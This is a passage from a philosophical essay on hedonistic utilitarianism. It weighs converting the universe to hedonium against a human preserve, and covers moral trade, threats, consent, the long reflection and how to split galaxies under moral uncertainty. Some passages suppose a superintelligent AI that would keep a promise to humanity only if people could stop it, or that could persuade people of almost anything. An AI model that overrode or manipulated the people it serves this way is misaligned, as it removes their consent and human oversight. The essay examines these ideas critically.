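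The Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around us, would be a more natural preserve than the Milky Way alone, because the Milky Way will eventually merge with the Andromeda galaxy. Preserving the Local Group would set aside about one galaxy in 360 million. In roughly 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have carried everything else too far away for anyone outside the group to interfere with it.

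Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks these fractions are irrelevant. Whoever programs the AI is choosing only what happens in the Milky Way, because the other galaxies become hedonium either way. Häggström supposes that the preserve would support 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium in the same galaxy would support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than any wrong anyone has committed. He compares pointing to the hedonium elsewhere to excusing a murder because over seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he doesn't see how it can be consistent, as Bostrom says it is, with placing great weight on morality.

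On the total view, this objection is correct. The value of hedonium in one galaxy doesn't depend on how much there is in the others. But a hedonist could agree to the preserve in exchange for the rest. If offering a preserve made people even slightly less likely to block the whole project, it would be worth giving up a billionth of the energy. For example, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% would add about 20 million times as much expected value as the preserve would take away. This is a reason to keep a promise to humanity, but not to make one if nobody could stop the AI.

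Häggström (2021) presents a dilemma in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover this and act on it, building a superintelligence would doom us. If we can choose the AI's values instead, we have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Häggström calls Bostrom's attempt to achieve both "astonishing".

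Some supporters of hedonium would convert only matter outside solar systems that contain life. They hope this would calm people's fears and leave room for art and culture, in case something besides pleasure matters. Hedonists would give up even less than under Bostrom's preserve, since the Sun provides only about a hundred-billionth of the Milky Way's starlight. But humanity would be left with one star and nowhere to expand. A preserve of any size satisfies only people who want a limited amount of something. One critic, for example, objected to giving up 99.9999% of the universe because they wanted to fill much of it with art, culture and many kinds of conscious beings. The critic was happy for hedonists to make hedonium with their own share, or to trade.

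### What each side could trade

*Moral trade* defines its subject as an exchange that people with different moral views all think makes the world better. Suppose Greg cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. If Greg gives money to an anti-poverty charity in return for Paul becoming a vegetarian, both can approve of the result without either changing his mind.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies this idea to galaxies. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small group were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take everything else. Suppose that, without a deal, the majority has a 90% chance of controlling the universe and the utilitarians a 10% chance, and that neither values what the other would build. Their expected values are then 0.9 and 0.1. Under the deal, both get almost 1. So a group with little power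 might get nearly all the galaxies, because it is the only group that wants them.

Trade can also be worthwhile when some people want their share of resources sooner, are more willing to take risks, or care particularly about planets like Earth. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that rivals may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything, and that people who want to reduce suffering could gain from such deals. Even a hedonist with a linear view, who values a 10% chance of the whole universe as much as a guaranteed 10% of it, can benefit from compromise by avoiding the losses of a fight.

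Trade works much less well when both views are linear. If hedonists get 70% of the resources, pluralists get 30%, and any galaxy one side gains is lost to the other. Both sides can do better only if they find something they both value highly. Forethought suggests a society of beings who are very blissful and wise. If each side started with half the resources, each should prefer to build that society everywhere only if it achieved more than half the value that side thought possible. In the earlier example, rich minds produced 2% as much pleasure per joule as pared-down minds, so a hedonist would refuse.

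Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In an example from Forethought, two people value worship but worship different gods, while a third cares mostly about the environment. Each worshipper has more to gain from trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Two hedonists could be in the same position as the worshippers if they agreed that only pleasure matters but disagreed about which experience is most pleasant, or which physical systems produce it most efficiently. Each would want every galaxy and might think the other's hedonium nearly worthless.

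Easygoing partners may also become scarce as people get richer. Someone with a million times today's wealth would soon run out of ordinary things to buy and might start to care about things they can never have enough of. A preserve would not satisfy someone who wanted, to take Forethought's examples, to collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or run thousands of blissful copies of themselves.

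### Threats and broken promises

Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result may be worse, in his view, than if they had never met. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have put to good use. Threats to make dolorium would work on hedonists in the same way.

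Even a few executed threats could destroy most of the value of the future for people who give suffering extra weight. In the table above, three star systems of suffering were enough to reduce the value to 0.25 when the limit applied separately. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose out to people who are more willing. Forethought thinks superintelligence could solve the problem of trust by making contracts impossible to break. But it isn't clear that everyone would agree to a legal system that banned threats, since anyone who profited from them would have a reason to oppose it.

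Without such contracts, the humans in the preserve would have little to bargain with once hedonists controlled billions of galaxies and humans controlled one. A hedonist who thinks like Häggström's programmer would then have a strong reason to take the last galaxy too. Under majority rule, hedonists could be the losers instead. Forethought notes that a majority could ban something it doesn't value but that a minority values enormously, and hedonium would be an obvious candidate.

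If nobody could carry out threats that destroy value, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future on every view it considers except linear ones. This is encouraging for people who want a common-sense utopia, but much less so for hedonistic utilitarians, who have to hope to win most of the resources or find trading partners who are easily satisfied.

### The people who already exist

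The total view gives no special protection to people already alive, so a strict hedonistic utilitarian would replace us with hedonium as readily as they would convert an empty planet. Leaving the Earth its sunlight, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, would use only one part in 2 × 10²⁹ of the reachable starlight. But if a blissful mind needed 1 watt, as in the earlier example, that sunlight could run about 25 million such minds for every person now alive.

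In a 2026 short story, a six-and-a-half-year-old girl called Emma is waiting for a hedonium shockwave that has already swallowed some nearby stars. She knows it will turn everything into happiness, and assumes she will be there to enjoy it. She plans to have sweets for dinner every day and a cat she can talk to. The adults around her keep bursting into tears, and her father has thrown out the calendars because her mother cried whenever she looked at them.

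Some readers supposed that the shockwave would make Emma and her parents happy. On the more usual reading, it will take them apart and use their atoms to make minds that have nothing to do with them. One reader who had welcomed the shockwave changed their mind about its effect on Emma, but still thought it better overall because it would end so much intense suffering on Earth. The total view implies this too, but it isn't what Emma is looking forward to, and turning her atoms into hedonium wouldn't benefit her.

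Another reader thought a universe of perfect experiences would clearly be better than one full of particular people having wonderful lives, but that converting anyone by force would still be wrong. This reader held that people own their bodies and belongings, and that others must not take them, even to put them to better use. Someone who believes this can accept the hedonist's ranking of outcomes while rejecting the utilitarian claim that we should always bring about the best one.

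A critic replied that property rights are only a rule of thumb, which we respect because doing so usually makes people better off. Anyone who could produce far more wellbeing directly should therefore ignore them. The critic pointed out that we put down incurably ill pets without their consent. They also argued that evolution gave animals and people a drive to live and reproduce even when they are suffering terribly. Nobody consented to having this drive, and a refusal to be converted might only reflect it.

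The comparison with pets is weak. A vet puts down a dying dog for the dog's own sake, and the dog can't understand the decision. Most people can understand what hedonium is, and making it wouldn't be for their sake. The argument about evolution is much weaker for Emma's father, who has good reasons of his own for wanting his daughter to grow up, than for someone whose life is unbearable but who can't bring themselves to end it. Every preference has some cause we didn't choose, so if that made refusal meaningless, it would make consent meaningless too.

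The critic also suggested a compromise in which existing beings could choose for themselves, but all later ones would become hedonium. They would drop the objection about consent if people had free will, though they still worried that the universe might have some purpose besides wellbeing. The compromise would respect Emma's choice but prevent her from having children who could make their own. It would also be hard to tell whether people had freely agreed, because a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. One reader thought it would be a bad sign if a superintelligence couldn't persuade us. Another thought it might be right to override what people want now if they would agree with the superintelligence after enough reflection. But in that case, the superintelligence could let them reflect first.

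### Waiting before deciding

MacAskill has proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best. He calls this the long reflection. People spend months choosing a career that will last decades, so it seems reasonable to spend centuries on a decision whose effects could last billions of years. Waiting would also let people alive today live out their lives.

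Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies out of reach for each year of delay. But even after a billion years, the loss is only about 20% of the reachable galaxies, so Ord (2020) argues against haste in *The precipice*.

Waiting would sacrifice three galaxies, an enormous loss however many others there are, but it could improve what happens in all the others. Häggström's objection to the preserve therefore doesn't apply in the same way here, because giving humans the Milky Way does nothing to improve the hedonium elsewhere.

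However, reflection may not bring people to agree. Forethought compares it to people walking from the same place in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moral views might diverge in the same way, especially if people redesign their minds or rely on AI advisers with different personalities. If there are no objective moral truths, there is little reason to expect everyone to settle on the same ideal. If there are, the truth might seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. Forethought doubts that most people would follow advice they strongly disliked, even from a wiser version of themselves.

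A long reflection also requires everyone to wait, because a single faction that launched its probes early could claim most of the universe while the others were still thinking. The proposal therefore needs some of the same agreements as the preserve, and people would have to reach them before knowing which ideal they will end up supporting.

### Dividing resources when you aren't sure

Suppose that after all this reflection, someone thinks there is a 60% chance that hedonism is right and a 40% chance that pluralism is, and that both views are linear. If they treat the best future on each view as equally valuable, they maximise expected value by turning everything into hedonium, because each galaxy of hedonium adds 0.6 units of expected value and each galaxy of rich lives adds 0.4. But there would then be a 40% chance that they had wasted the universe. They could instead divide the galaxies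 60 to 40, in proportion to their confidence in each view. The expected value would fall from 60% to 52% of the best possible, but they would be certain to achieve at least 40%.

The choice is easier if the pluralist view is easygoing. Let p be the chance that hedonism is right, N the number of reachable galaxies and k the number reserved for rich lives. Suppose that, on the pluralist view, k galaxies achieve k/(k + 1) of all possible value, so the first galaxy alone achieves half. If the best futures on the two views are equally valuable, the expected value is:

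p(1 − k/N) + (1 − p)k/(k + 1)

This is highest when k = √((1 − p)N/p) − 1. We could also compare the views differently, by assuming that the first galaxy of rich lives is worth exactly as much on the pluralist view as a galaxy of hedonium is on the hedonist view. With 20 billion galaxies, the two methods give very different results:

| Chance that pluralism is right | Galaxies to reserve if the best futures are equally valuable | Galaxies to reserve if the first galaxy is worth the same on each view |
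|---|---|---|
| 40% | 115,000 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 47,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 14,000 | 0 |

Bostrom's offer of one galaxy looks too small on the first method, even to someone who is 99% sure of hedonism, and too large on the second. Neither moral view determines which method to use. Forethought argues against the first method. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. If we always treat the best futures as equally valuable, that discovery should have made people give linear views less than a billionth of their previous weight when choosing between options on Earth, which seems absurd.

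This is a good objection to the first method as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the second is right. Someone who can't decide between them could still reserve 115,000 galaxies, and the hedonist would lose less than a thousandth of 1% of the universe.
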